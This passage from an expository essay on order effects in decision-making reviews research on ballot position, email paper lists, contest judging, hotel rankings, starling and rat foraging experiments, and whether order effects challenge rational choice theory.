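The estimates for the two main parties in general elections have standard errors of about half a percentage point, so Ho and Imai could have missed a small effect but not one the size of Bush's supposed gain. In a general election, a voter who wants the Democrat can look for the party's name wherever it appears on the ballot. In a primary every candidate belongs to the same party, and in a nonpartisan race the ballot names no parties, so she would have to learn something about the candidates. Ho and Imai suggest that she reads down the ballot until reading another name no longer seems worth the effort. They calculate that name order could have changed the winner in up to 12% of the primaries.

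In the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, the order of candidates' names on the ballot rotated from precinct to precinct. Koppell and Steen, in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, found that in 71 of 79 contests, candidates did better when listed first than in any other position.

Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, studied 7,846 races for Californian city councils, school boards and community college boards. If ballot position had no effect, candidates in each position should have won 50.3% of the time. Those listed first won 55.1% of the time, those listed second 49.6%, those in the middle 47.7% and those listed last 49.0%. Being listed first therefore turned about one in ten would-be defeats into a victory.

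These races also provide an unusual test of satisficing. Many of them fill two or three seats, and each voter has as many votes as there are seats. A satisficer reads down the ballot and votes for each candidate who is good enough until she runs out of votes. With at least two votes, she always considers the second candidate before running out, so candidates listed first and second should do equally well. But in the 5,218 races for two or three seats, candidates listed first won 3,099 times, those listed second 2,819 and those listed third 2,738.

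Some voters may not have realised that they had several votes. Meredith and Salant had records of individual ballots from one school board election with three seats. Of those who voted in the race, 66% used all three votes and about a quarter used only one. If everyone had used only one, satisficing could explain why the first-listed candidate beat the second, but the second should then have beaten the third by nearly as much.

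Stronger candidates also gained more from being listed first. In races with five or more candidates, it added 2.5 points to the vote of a candidate near the bottom of the range and 4.4 points to that of one near the top. If some voters ticked the first name without reading it, while everyone else read the whole ballot and picked the best candidate, being listed first would help weak and strong candidates equally. The difference in gains counts against that explanation.

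Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, found something similar in 23,000 local races with 85,000 candidates. Being listed first added 1.5 points to a candidate's vote on average, but incumbents gained about three times as much as other candidates. When no incumbent was running, candidates whose job title suggested relevant experience, such as teachers running for a school board, gained two to four times as much as the rest. Firoozi and Carney conclude that many voters read down the ballot until they find someone who looks qualified, but Meredith and Salant's results suggest this cannot be the whole explanation.

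The effect also shrank as the office became more important. Firoozi and Carney used Google searches to measure public interest in each type of office, and they estimate that being listed first added 2.3 points for the offices people searched for least and nothing for those they searched for most. Voters thus seem to put more effort into choices that matter more to them, as a rational chooser with limited time would.

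Freeder and colleagues found that, among non-incumbents, non-white candidates gained more (1.9 points) than white candidates (1.2 points). They suggest that voters are more likely to overlook non-white candidates, who therefore benefit more from a prominent place. All three studies of local races use the same archive of Californian elections, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of different states would be. Because ballots are secret, these studies also cannot show whether a particular voter missed a name or read it and had no preference.

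Order can also mislead voters who know what they want. On North Carolina ballots, presidential candidates appeared with their party's name, but until 2016 some or all candidates for statewide judgeships did not. Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, propose that some voters assumed the parties came in the same order in both races, so that if the Republican came first in the presidential race, they took the first judicial candidate to be a Republican too.

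The order of judicial candidates depended on their surnames, so it matched the party order of the presidential race in some contests and reversed it in others. In 2016 Donald Trump appeared above Hillary Clinton, while Michael Morgan, the Democrats' choice for the state's Supreme Court, appeared above his Republican opponent. Morgan won 52 of the 76 counties that Trump won. The ballot did not name the parties in Morgan's race, but it did in five races for a lower court, and the Republican in each of those won at least 87% of Trump's counties.

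Arlotto and colleagues used precinct results to compare six races with a reversed order and seven without. They estimate that the reversal led 12% of Democratic partisans and 15% of Republican partisans to vote for the wrong candidate. In 17 other judicial races, where the ballot named the parties, reversing the order had no such effect. This supports their explanation, although the comparison includes only six reversed races.

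Most of these mistakes cancel out in the totals. Suppose a precinct has 500 Democratic partisans and 500 Republican ones. At the estimated rates, 60 Democrats and 77 Republicans would vote for the wrong candidate. The Democrat would gain only 17 votes, even though 137 people voted against their own party. A study of how often the first-listed candidate wins would miss nearly all of these mistakes. The voters who made them may have read every name and had a firm preference, but they drew a false conclusion from the order.

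Ballot order may also change how candidates campaign. Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz (2020), in *How Campaigns Respond to Ballot Position*, studied a lottery for ballot positions in Colombia. Campaigns that drew the top position won more votes, but they also changed their behaviour before the vote, so better campaigning may explain part of their advantage. Ho and Imai think this is unlikely in California, where the draw takes place late in the campaign.

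Ballot order can still affect votes when voters rank the candidates. *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* reports that individual ballot positions mattered less in 2022 ranked-choice elections, but that some voters ranked the candidates in a pattern that followed the ballot's layout. Shuffling the names does not prevent this.

### A weekly list of economics papers

Every Monday, the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues used two years of data, with about 20 papers a week, to study how a paper's place on the list affected its readership.

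| | Gain from first place | Gain from last place |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the abstract | 33% | 10% |
| Downloads | 29% | 17% |
| Citations | 27% | Not clearly different from zero |

The average paper had 13.6 citations, so first place was worth between three and four more.

At the time, papers appeared on the list in the order in which they cleared a series of checks, and authors could not predict this order. It was related to the day on which authors submitted a paper and to how long the checks took, but neither was related to the paper's later citations, and papers by star economists were no more likely to come first. This design is weaker than randomisation, but the remaining differences between papers are unlikely to explain an effect of this size. The NBER began to randomise the order in September 2015, in response to these findings.

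A voter with one vote has to give up every other candidate, whereas a subscriber can open as many papers as she likes. She may open the first and not the twelfth without having compared them, so her clicks are better evidence of her attention than of her preferences. The same is true of citations, since she cannot cite a paper she has never noticed. Some subscribers may also have taken the top position as a recommendation, which the data cannot rule out.

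If readers tire, or stop once they have found enough to read, views should decline gradually down the list. Feenberg and colleagues found such a decline, of about 1% per place, but the first paper received far more views than this decline would predict. They suggest that busy readers skim the list and notice the papers in the most prominent places. Expertise made little difference, as first place still raised views by 28% among readers at universities, compared with 34% among all readers in the same analysis.

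### Performances in front of a jury

In a contest, the jury hears the performers one at a time and has to sit through all of them, so no performer loses out because the judges stopped early. The Queen Elisabeth Competition, a Belgian contest for classical musicians, sets the playing order by lot, yet Glejser and Heyndels found that musicians who played later generally got better results.

A draw is fair in that everyone has the same chance of a good place, but whoever draws a bad one is still at a disadvantage. Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025) point out that contestants in music competitions may keep an early or late place from round to round, so an unlucky pianist would have the same disadvantage each time. They cite evidence of position effects from as early as the 1960 Chopin competition in Warsaw.

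Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, examined the Eurovision Song Contest and the World and European figure-skating championships. Eurovision juries gave their marks after each song in some years and at the end of the contest in others. Later performers received higher marks under both systems, and also in skating, where judges mark each skater straight away. Better memory for recent performers cannot explain all of these results, because judges who mark each performance immediately don't have to remember it.

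The luck of the draw in skating can also carry over from the first round to the second. Skaters with better marks in the first round perform later in the second, so someone who draws a late place in the first round is likely to perform late again. Skaters with late places in the first round get better marks in both rounds.

It is less clear how much position affects who wins. The psychologist Jeremy Dean, in *Important Eurovision research*, quotes a newspaper report that the last act had a 13% chance of winning and the first act 6%. ESCToday's *American study best way to come first is to go last* gives the period as 1957 to 2003. Over those 47 contests, the percentages amount to about six wins for the last act and three for the first, so different results in two contests could have closed most of the gap. ESCToday also reports that each act was 2% less likely to win than the next one. With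 20 acts, this would make the last a little under 50% more likely to win than the first, while the 13% and 6% figures make it about twice as likely. The rise in marks is firmer evidence because it is based on every performance, not just the winners.

Bruine de Bruin suggests that judges concentrate on what is new about each performer, as people did with the college rooms in her experiment with Keren. In BioEd Online's *Compete last finish first*, she puts it as "did the last one have this neat new thing?" Nearly everyone at a championship is good, so most of the new features are good too, and later performers get higher marks.

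A sensible judge might also be cautious at first. Suppose marks run from 0 to 10 and the judge does not know how good the field is. If she gives the first performer a 10, she cannot give a better one a higher mark later. So she may keep her early marks near the middle of the scale and use the ends more freely once she has seen a few performers. An excellent performer would then get a higher mark by appearing late, and a terrible one by appearing early. In a strong field, average marks would also rise as the contest went on. This caution would be reasonable given what the judge knows at each point, but still unfair to whoever goes first.

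Researchers cannot use these contests to separate the effect of order on the judges from its effect on the performers. Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First* notes that the performances may depend on the order. A singer who goes on late faces a livelier audience, and a skater may know what score she has to beat.

A baking contest avoids this difficulty because the bakers have finished before the judging starts. On the television show *The Great British Bake Off*, expert judges taste everyone's attempt at the same recipe without knowing who made it, and then rank the dishes. In *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025) found that the judges favoured the first dish they tasted, both on this show and in other English-language versions of it. So expert juries who judge every option do not always favour late ones.

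### Hotels, insurance and made-to-order cars

Travel websites usually try to put the most appealing hotels at the top, but for a time Expedia showed about 30% of its users a random order. In *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, Greminger (2021) analysed 51,510 of these searches from 2012 and 2013. Users saw 26 hotels on average, and everyone in the data clicked on at least one. About 8% booked a room.

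| | Average per hotel | Gain from moving up one place | Gain from moving from the middle to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 4.39% | 0.14 points | 1.82 points |
| Chance of a booking | 0.27% | 0.008 points | 0.10 points |

Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raises clicks by about 40% of their average and bookings by about 38%. Because the two increases are so similar, a higher place seems to bring a hotel more visitors without making each visitor like it more or be more likely to book. Ursu's earlier study of the same data also found that position affected which hotels people clicked on but not which of those they booked.

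Among hotels with otherwise average features, cheap ones gained more from a higher position than expensive ones, and hotels that were more attractive overall gained more than unattractive ones. Suppose that 10% of the people who notice hotel A click on it, but only 2% of those who notice hotel B, and that everyone sees the top of the list but only half scroll far enough to see the middle. Moving A from the middle to the top then raises its chance of a click by five percentage points, while moving B raises its chance by one. A good position helps appealing options most, as it did incumbents and strong candidates on Californian ballots.

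Earlier studies of these data assumed that users could see the whole list at once, and that clicking on a hotel took more effort the further down it was. In Greminger's model, a user first sees only the top of the list. She can then scroll down to uncover another hotel, click on one she has uncovered to learn more, book one she has clicked on, or leave. Scrolling and clicking take effort, but she can always return to a hotel she has seen. Each action has a score, which is the guaranteed payoff that would make her indifferent between settling for it and taking the action. The best policy is to take the action with the highest score at each step. The accountant's threshold of 0.8, when each look reduced the payoff by 0.02, was a score of this kind.

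The model also allows users to expect worse hotels further down the list. Without this, it could not explain the behaviour of users who booked nothing. If every new hotel took the same effort to uncover and had the same expected quality, a user who found scrolling worthwhile once would keep scrolling until she found a hotel she liked or reached the end. Position would then hardly affect these users' clicks. In the data, position did affect them, so these users must have expected the hotels to get worse or found scrolling more tiresome as they went on. Expecting worse hotels would have been wrong for a random list, but it is reasonable on a site that usually puts its best hotels first.

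Expedia's data do not record how far anyone scrolled, so Greminger had to infer this from clicks and bookings. Because the listings were in random order, the data reliably show that position matters, but the estimate of how much of the effect comes from effort and how much from expectations depends on the model.

If a website can predict what suits its customers, it can use the order of options to help them choose. Dellaert, Johnson and Baker (2019), in *Choice Architecture for Healthier Insurance Choices*, tested two ways of doing this with health insurance, in experiments and in a field study of more than 40,000 people choosing real policies. One method listed the policies from best to worst according to a prediction for each customer, and the other put a few policies on the first screen with the rest one click away. They report that the two can reduce customers' mistakes by hundreds of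 dollars a year. They also cite a study of one large American firm where most employees chose a policy that was worse than another on offer, and paid 42% more than they needed to for equivalent cover.

Such a list helps only if the prediction is good. Dellaert and colleagues would expect a more or less random selection on the first screen to lead to worse choices, because people would concentrate on it and overlook better policies one click away. The measured savings also depend on the researchers' view of which policy is best. For example, if a customer pays more to keep her own doctor, a calculation that leaves out doctors would wrongly count her choice as a mistake.

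Sellers can also vary the order of decisions within a single purchase. Levav and colleagues changed which attribute, such as the engine or the interior colour, came first for people customising suits and cars. People who started with the attributes that offered the most options were more likely to accept the standard option later, and among car buyers the order changed the average price by about €1,500. This resembles the fatigue that de Lara and Dean found on long menus. It is not a position effect, because the options for each attribute stayed in the same order.

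### When early places gain and when late ones do

Options near the top tend to do best when people can stop reading before the end, as they did with voters, subscribers and hotel guests. Later options tend to do better when people have to judge all of them and their marks drift upwards. In music, song and skating contests, where juries have to judge everyone, later performers did better. Most of the evidence fits this pattern, but both tendencies have exceptions.

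The last option on a list sometimes gains too. The last paper in the NBER's email got more views and downloads than its place would suggest. Firoozi and Carney found that in races with five or more candidates, the last one also gained, by about half as much as the first. Readers who stop at a random depth could not cause this, since they are most likely to miss the last option. Some people probably jump to the end, like the law students who picked the first, middle and last papers. But in Californian local elections, candidates in the middle did worst.

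Satisficing could explain the result among voters who feel they have to choose someone, if they take the last option when none is good enough. This explanation is less convincing for subscribers, who can close the email without choosing anything.

Tasting is the exception among contests, since the Bake Off judges favoured the first dish, much as the Ontario tasters favoured the first of several identical wines. Marking at the end does not explain the difference, because Eurovision juries preferred later songs even when they waited until the end to vote. The first mouthful or sip may seem the strongest, which has no obvious counterpart in music or skating. Judges can also look back at the finished dishes, but not at a song that has ended. No study has varied these features separately. Making people judge every option protects the late ones from neglect but does not by itself give them an advantage.

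## Animals that meet options one at a time: the starling experiments

A starling looking for grubs walks through short grass, stopping to probe the ground. When it finds signs of prey, it can dig or keep searching. A wild starling probably meets most of its prey one at a time, although laboratories can easily offer a bird two foods at once. In *Darwin's "tug-of-war" vs. starlings' "horse-racing"* (2010), Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that animals' ways of deciding are adaptations to meeting options singly, and that animals use these same methods when they face two options at once.

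### When to leave a prey alone

The ecologist Eric Charnov worked out in 1976 when a forager should pass up food. Suppose it searches for b seconds on average before each encounter, and meets prey X with probability p and prey Y otherwise. X provides an amount of food a_X and takes d_X seconds to pursue and eat, and likewise for Y. A forager that takes everything gets food at the rate

(p × a_X + (1 − p) × a_Y) / (p × d_X + (1 − p) × d_Y + b),

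while one that takes only X gets

(p × a_X) / (p × d_X + b).

In both formulas, the top is the average food per encounter and the bottom is the average time per encounter. Taking Y as well as X adds (1 − p) × a_Y to the top and (1 − p) × d_Y to the bottom. This raises the rate only if a_Y/d_Y, the food per second that Y provides once found, is higher than the rate from taking X alone. Like the accountant's threshold, the threshold for accepting Y depends on what else is likely to come along.

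In *Rational Choice, Context Dependence, and the Value of Information in European Starlings*, Freidin and Kacelnik (2011) applied these formulas to an experiment with artificial prey. Each "prey" was a lit key that, when pecked, delivered two food pellets after a delay. The delays were 3 and 8 seconds in one context and 13 and 35 seconds in the other. With an average search time of 2 seconds and both prey in a context equally common, the rates in pellets per second are as follows.

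| Context | Takes both prey | Takes only the better prey | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 seconds | 0.267 | 0.286 | 7% |
| 13 and 35 seconds | 0.077 | 0.118 | 53% |
| Average of the two | 0.172 | 0.202 | 17% |

A bird that follows Charnov's rule rejects the 8-second prey in the first, rich context because it can soon expect a 3-second prey. In the second, poor context, it accepts the 13-second prey, although this is worse than the 8-second prey, because it has no better use for its time.

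However, if search took slightly longer, more than 2.5 seconds instead of 2, the bird would do better to accept the 8-second prey. The formulas assume that birds recognise and reject prey instantly, so an extra half-second of pecking per encounter would be enough to reverse the conclusion. The case for rejecting the 35-second prey is much stronger, since it holds until search takes 11 seconds.

### Knowing the context helps and hurts

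Freidin and Kacelnik trained eight starlings in both contexts. In one condition, the colour of the light that started each trial showed which context the bird was in. In the other, the colour was unrelated to the context. The birds sometimes chose between a prey and a key that ended the trial and started the next one at once, the equivalent of walking on. At other times they chose between two prey, including the 8-second and 13-second ones, which belonged to different contexts.

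The 8-second and 13-second prey both give two pellets, so a bird choosing between them should take the 8-second one, whatever the context. The starlings did prefer it when the light was uninformative (t = 3.84, P < 0.004), but showed no clear preference when the light signalled the context (t = 0.82, P = 0.22), and the difference between the conditions was significant (P = 0.025). The 13-second prey had been the better option in its context and the 8-second prey the worse option in its own, and the signal seems to have strengthened the birds' memory of this.

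With the signal, the birds' accept-or-reject decisions came closer to Charnov's rule. They rejected the 8-second prey more often (P = 0.049) and accepted the 13-second prey more often (P = 0.017). The second change is better evidence of improvement, because accepting the best prey in a context is right however long the search takes. All three differences went in the predicted direction, but with only eight birds, none would remain significant after a strict correction for three tests.

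While waiting for food, the birds pecked faster at the 8-second key than at the 13-second key during the first 8 seconds, and the signal did not affect this difference. This suggests that they knew which food came sooner, yet they did not prefer it.

### A race between responses

Charnov's rule describes when an animal should accept a prey item, but not how it decides. The rule is also all-or-nothing, whereas real animals often take an option on some occasions and leave it on others. The sequential choice model, which Shapiro, Siller and Kacelnik proposed in 2008, addresses both limitations. It assumes that an animal learns a value for each option when it meets that option alone. The higher the value compared with what else is around, the sooner the animal tends to respond, though its response time varies from one encounter to the next. When two options appear together, each produces a response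 time as it would alone, and the animal takes the option with the shorter time without comparing the two options.

Suppose a bird responds to a good option presented alone after 1 or 3 seconds, and to a poor option presented alone after 2 or 6 seconds, with the two times equally likely in each case. If both options appear together, there are four equally likely combinations of these times.

| Good option's time | Poor option's time | What the bird takes |
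|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 seconds | Good option, after 1 second |
| 1 second | 6 seconds | Good option, after 1 second |
| 3 seconds | 2 seconds | Poor option, after 2 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 6 seconds | Good option, after 3 seconds |

The bird takes the good option 75% of the time, so the model explains why a preference can be partial. The model also predicts that the bird responds faster to an option when choosing it from the pair than when meeting it alone, because slow responses tend to lose the race and an observer never sees the losing times. The average response time falls from 2 seconds to 1.67 for the good option, and from 4 seconds to 2 for the poor one. Responses to the poor option speed up more because it wins only when its response is unusually fast.

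Many models of decision-making instead assume that an animal compares options at the moment of choice, as Charles Darwin did when he listed reasons under "Marry" and "Not Marry". Comparison takes time, so an animal that compares options should respond more slowly to two than to one. Experimenters can therefore test the two accounts by timing responses to the same option alone and in a pair.

### How well the race predicts starlings' choices

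In *Sequential and simultaneous choices*, Freidin, Aw and Kacelnik (2009) tested Charnov's rule and the race model together. During training, starlings met two food options and a key that skipped to the next trial, always one at a time. The experimenters then offered these in pairs. Both theories correctly predicted which member of each pair the birds would prefer, and the birds' response times during training closely tracked the strength of these preferences.

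In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) gave the race model a harder test. Seven starlings learned about options with delays of 5 and 10 seconds in one context, and 10 and 20 seconds in another. The two 10-second options were equally good, but one was the worse option in its context and the other was the better. To predict the birds' choices, the researchers repeatedly drew one response time for each option from encounters in which it appeared alone, and counted how often each option had the faster time.

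| Choice | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| The 10-second option from the poor context over the one from the rich context | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| The 5-second option over the 10-second option from the poor context | 62.1% | 80.2% |

The first prediction was almost exact, but the second greatly understated the birds' preference. In the second comparison, the birds took only 0.57 and 0.65 seconds to respond to the two options, so they may have been responding as fast as they physically could. A difference in value would then not show up in their response times. But if the birds still had a strong preference when their response times were nearly equal, something other than the race must have contributed to it, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge.

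The preference between the two 10-second options is evidence that starlings learn values before they choose. The birds pecked at similar rates while waiting for both, so they had not misremembered one delay as shorter. Hunger during learning also affects later preferences. The review *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) describes starlings that learned about one food source when hungry and another after a meal. They later preferred the source they had learned about when hungry, whether or not they were hungry when choosing. Pigeons, fish and grasshoppers gave similar results. If the starlings had worked out each option's value only when choosing, their hunger at that moment should have mattered more.

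How quickly a starling responds to an option presented alone can predict its later choices, even when those choices get it less food. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015), Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik offered six starlings two options with a 10-second wait. One gave food 20% of the time and showed immediately whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time, but the bird had to wait to find out. The birds chose the first option 99.9% of the time, giving up 60% of the food they could have had. They had also responded to it faster when it appeared alone.

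Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this preference by what a wild predator would do. A predator that learned its prey was certain to escape would give up the chase and save the time, but the birds in the experiment could not do this. If search time is ignored, the informative option would take such a predator an average of 2 seconds of chasing per encounter and provide 0.1 rewards a second, compared with 0.05 for the other option. If search time is included, the informative option is better only when finding each prey takes less than about 3.3 seconds. The explanation therefore works only if searches are very short or the birds largely ignore search time when choosing.

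Rats behaved differently in *Rats' performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*. They preferred the option that rewarded them more often, even when they could not leave an option that would bring no reward.

### Are choices faster than single encounters?

*Choosing fast and simply* (Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, 2020) provides the clearest support for the prediction about speed. The researchers trained starlings on six options that paid one, two or four pellets after 5, 10 or 20 seconds. The birds met each option alone and in all 15 possible pairs. Nine birds completed the experiment, and on average they responded to an option at least as fast when choosing it from a pair as when they met it alone (F = 7.307, P = 0.027). The effect was strongest for the options they chose least. They took the one-pellet, 10-second option about 25 seconds sooner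 from a pair than when they met it alone.

The birds also preferred four pellets after 10 seconds to two pellets after 5. Both options give the same food per second of waiting, but the larger meal requires fewer searches for the same amount of food. The birds' preferences best fitted a rule that counted only 8% of the 45-second gap between trials. This suggests that starlings mostly ignore search time when choosing.

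The results of the 2013 experiment were less clear. Responses to one of the 10-second options were faster in choices, as the model predicted, but the difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.075). Responses were not significantly slower in choices for any option. In their 2022 review, Kacelnik and colleagues list four studies that found faster responses in choices and two that found no change. They point out that the effect is hard to detect, because animals already respond to good options almost as fast as they can and rarely choose poor ones.

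Faster choices are strong evidence against a slow comparison, but not against a brief one. If the race saves several seconds on a poor option, a comparison lasting a tenth of a second would be undetectable. It might be detectable with a good option, where the race saves little, but an experiment with seven or nine birds could easily miss it.

### What rats add

According to the review, studies have found only faster responses or no change, but an earlier study of rats had found slower responses. Vandaele, Lenoir and colleagues (2021), in *Probing the decision-making mechanisms underlying choice between drug and nondrug rewards*, reanalysed 12 years of experiments in which rats chose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. Of 31 rats with little training, 29 preferred saccharin, and these 29 took longer to choose it over cocaine than to take it when it was offered alone (P < 0.0001).

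Another 150 rats had first spent several weeks learning about the two rewards separately. Those that preferred cocaine or had no clear preference responded faster for cocaine in choices than in single trials, as the race account predicts. Response times for saccharin did not differ significantly between choices and single trials. Vandaele and colleagues conclude that neither account describes all choices. They think rats compare options at first, and that their choices become more like a race as they turn into habits.

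An experiment with thirsty rats also supports this. The rats chose between water and cocaine, and at first they took about as long to choose water as to take it when it was the only option. The experimenters then repeatedly let them drink their fill before and during some sessions, so that water was no longer always worth having. By the end, the rats took longer to choose water than to take it when it was the only option, as if they had started comparing the two options again.

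But in Vandaele and colleagues' choice procedure, every session began with four single-option trials, followed by eight choices. Tiredness, thirst or the effects of earlier rewards could therefore have contributed to differences between the two kinds of trial. These factors would not easily explain why the differences changed with training, but the trained and untrained rats came from separate experiments.

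Practice can also make the race model harder to test. In *The Valuation Cost Decreases as a Function of Extended Exposure*, Camarena Pérez and García-Leal (2017) gave eight rats 48 sessions with two options that had the same average delay, one fixed and one variable. During the first half, response times averaged 15.3 seconds in choices and 20.3 seconds in single trials, as the model predicts. In the second half, the difference was similar in size but no longer significant. The rats strongly preferred the variable delay, but their response times to the two options became too similar to predict this preference. Response times were significantly related to preference only in the first six sessions, and based on the paper's description of its coding, that relationship was opposite to the predicted direction.

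Other rat studies fit the model better. *A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports a median response time of 4.4 seconds in choices, compared with 7.6 and 11.4 seconds when each of the two options was presented alone. In *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, rats responded faster in single-option trials to the option they preferred in choices. But a model in which animals compare options would also predict the second result, since an animal may be quicker to take something it values more.

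### Do people race or compare?

García-Leal and Rodríguez Macías (2018) made the same comparison of response times in humans in a Spanish-language paper, *Análisis empírico del Modelo de Elección Secuencial en humanos*, though Kacelnik and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no such study. Forty-one Mexican students waited to watch parts of a video they liked. Each option specified a wait and a viewing time, such as 4 seconds for 20 seconds of video. Students took two to three times as long to respond when they had two options as when they had one, the opposite of what the race predicts. Their response times to single options helped predict their choices, but less well than the model implies.

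This is weaker evidence of comparison than it seems, because the students had to read the terms of each option. Two options gave them twice as much to read, which could explain much of the delay. Starlings learn what a symbol means through experience and have nothing to read. A fairer test would teach people the value of each symbol through experience too, and then show the symbols without text.

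More recent evidence suggests that people sometimes decide whether to accept or leave one option even when two are available. Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, asked 258 people to draw repeatedly from two decks. Aces earned money, and the share of aces in each deck kept changing. A person who compared the decks would be most likely to switch when they seemed about equally good, whereas someone who checked only whether the current deck was good enough would switch most when both were poor.

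People's switching looked more like the second pattern. Of the 254 people who used both decks, 118 were significantly more likely to stay with a deck when it had more aces, but only three also took the other deck into account in the way that comparison requires. Players could not see how many aces the other deck currently held, but the result was the same when Zid and colleagues used the values an ideal learner would have inferred. A threshold model also fitted people's choices better in all five experiments. Simulated players won more often by comparing the decks, so the task did not favour using a threshold.

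These results support the idea that people use a foraging rule even when they have two options in front of them, but they do not support the race in the sequential choice model. In that model, both options trigger a response, whereas a person using a threshold considers only the current option. Zid and colleagues also did not test whether people respond faster to two options than to one. *Mutual inclusivity improves decision-making by smoothing out choice's competitive edge* suggests that species may differ. In many models of human choice, a growing tendency to pick one option suppresses the tendency to pick another, but starlings seem to choose with little or no such suppression.

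### How often do animals meet two options at once?

The evolutionary argument depends on simultaneous encounters being rare. Monteiro and colleagues defend this with a simple probability calculation. If each of two kinds of prey is in view 1% of the time, independently of the other, a forager sees exactly one about 2% of the time and both only 0.01% of the time, so single encounters are almost 200 times as common. This calculation fails for prey that live in groups. Monteiro and colleagues reply that an animal must be able to hunt a single prey before it can benefit from choosing well among several, but this does not rule out a further adaptation for choosing.

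Animals that meet prey one at a time may still meet several potential mates at once, because many species court in groups. Hemingway, Vieira Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Choice overload constrains mate choice independent of energetic masking*, played recorded calls to 60 female treefrogs, which usually prefer longer calls. Each test had one long call and one, three or seven shorter ones, timed so that they never overlapped. The table shows results from tests without background noise, except for the last column, which also includes tests with noise.

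| Number of calls | Chose the long call | Average time to choose | Did not choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 114 seconds | 3% |
| 4 | 47% | 128 seconds | 3% |
| 8 | 21% | 163 seconds | 18% |

Hemingway and colleagues' results are relevant to the sequential choice model, though their study did not test it. A race between responses could explain why the long call won less often, since any extra call might trigger the fastest response. But adding a competitor to a race can never delay the winner, so a race could not explain why the frogs took longer and more often failed to choose. The extra calls must have changed how the frogs responded to the others, perhaps because the frogs were comparing them or found it harder to follow so many.

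Freidin and Kacelnik's conclusion that starlings benefit overall from remembering the context also depends on how often animals meet options one at a time. In their experiment, choosing the 13-second prey over the 8-second one wasted 5 seconds. Measured against the best rate available in each context, wrongly accepting the 8-second prey wasted the equivalent of 1 second, and wrongly rejecting the 13-second prey wasted the equivalent of 4. The signal made these last two mistakes less common, but it made the first, which wasted more time than either, more common. Whether the signal would help a wild bird depends on how much it changes each kind of decision and how often the bird makes each kind. Freidin and Kacelnik acknowledge that nobody has been able to measure the relative importance of the two kinds of decision in the wild for any species.

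## Do order effects refute rational choice theory?

People often choose differently when the same options come in a different order. This suggests an argument against rational choice theory:

1. A rational person's choice depends only on the set of options.
2. Changing the order of the options does not change the set.
3. People's choices change when the order changes.
4. So people do not always choose rationally.

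The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. It concerns the theory as a description of how people choose. Economists and philosophers also use the theory as a standard for how people should choose, and an order effect threatens that standard only if the choices involved seem reasonable. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, call such cases paradoxes because both the choices and the principle they violate seem rational.

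### Does a rational choice depend only on the set of options?

The accountant who received one offer a week followed the best possible rule, yet she took different jobs when the same four offers came in different orders. Her decision each week depended on both the job offered and the offers she could still expect.

One can keep the premise by defining the set of options more carefully. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define it by the objective information the person has about what is available. By this definition, the accountant's options in the first week are to take the job or wait for three unknown offers. If the offers arrived in a different order, her set would be different, so a different choice would not contradict the premise.

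This reply does not apply to someone who knows all the options and can compare them easily. The Ontario wine tasters had tried every sample and could choose any of them at the end, yet they favoured the first.

### Can a place in the order change an option?

A shopper who wants the cheapest hard drive can sort the search results by price and take the first one. Oliva and Zahn point out that always taking the first item makes little sense by itself but can be part of a rational procedure. If the website reversed the list without telling her, she would buy the most expensive drive. Both times she would have taken the drive she had reason to think was cheapest, so the different choices would not show that she had changed her mind about the drives.

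An option's place in the order can also matter in itself. Suppose a guest takes whichever biscuit her host offers first, shortbread or ginger, because she thinks it rude to turn one down. Her choice depends on the order if we describe her options as "shortbread" and "ginger biscuit", but not if we describe them as "accepting the first offer" and "turning it down", because she always accepts.

Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, used examples like this to argue that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent from the choices alone. In one example, quoted by Bossert and Suzumura (2008) in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, a diner politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but takes an apple when there are two. She violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, since removing an apple she did not take changes her choice from an apple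 to nothing. But she is only following a rule against taking the last apple.

In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home, because she learns something about the house from the extra option. Bossert and Suzumura therefore distinguish what she chooses from the outcomes she cares about, which include having tea in a house where people use cocaine and having tea in one where they don't. Suppose these are worth 0 and 10 to her, and staying at home is worth 5. She accepts the plain invitation if she thinks the chance of a drug-free house is above one half. The offer of cocaine reduces that chance to zero, so she stays at home.

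These examples change the menu rather than the order, but the same reasoning applies to order. An option's place in a list can carry information, as the offer of cocaine does, or affect what a norm permits, as the second apple does. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that people may care about the process of choosing, including who chooses. A guest may be happy for her host to give her the largest slice of cake but unwilling to take it herself.

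### The danger of explaining everything

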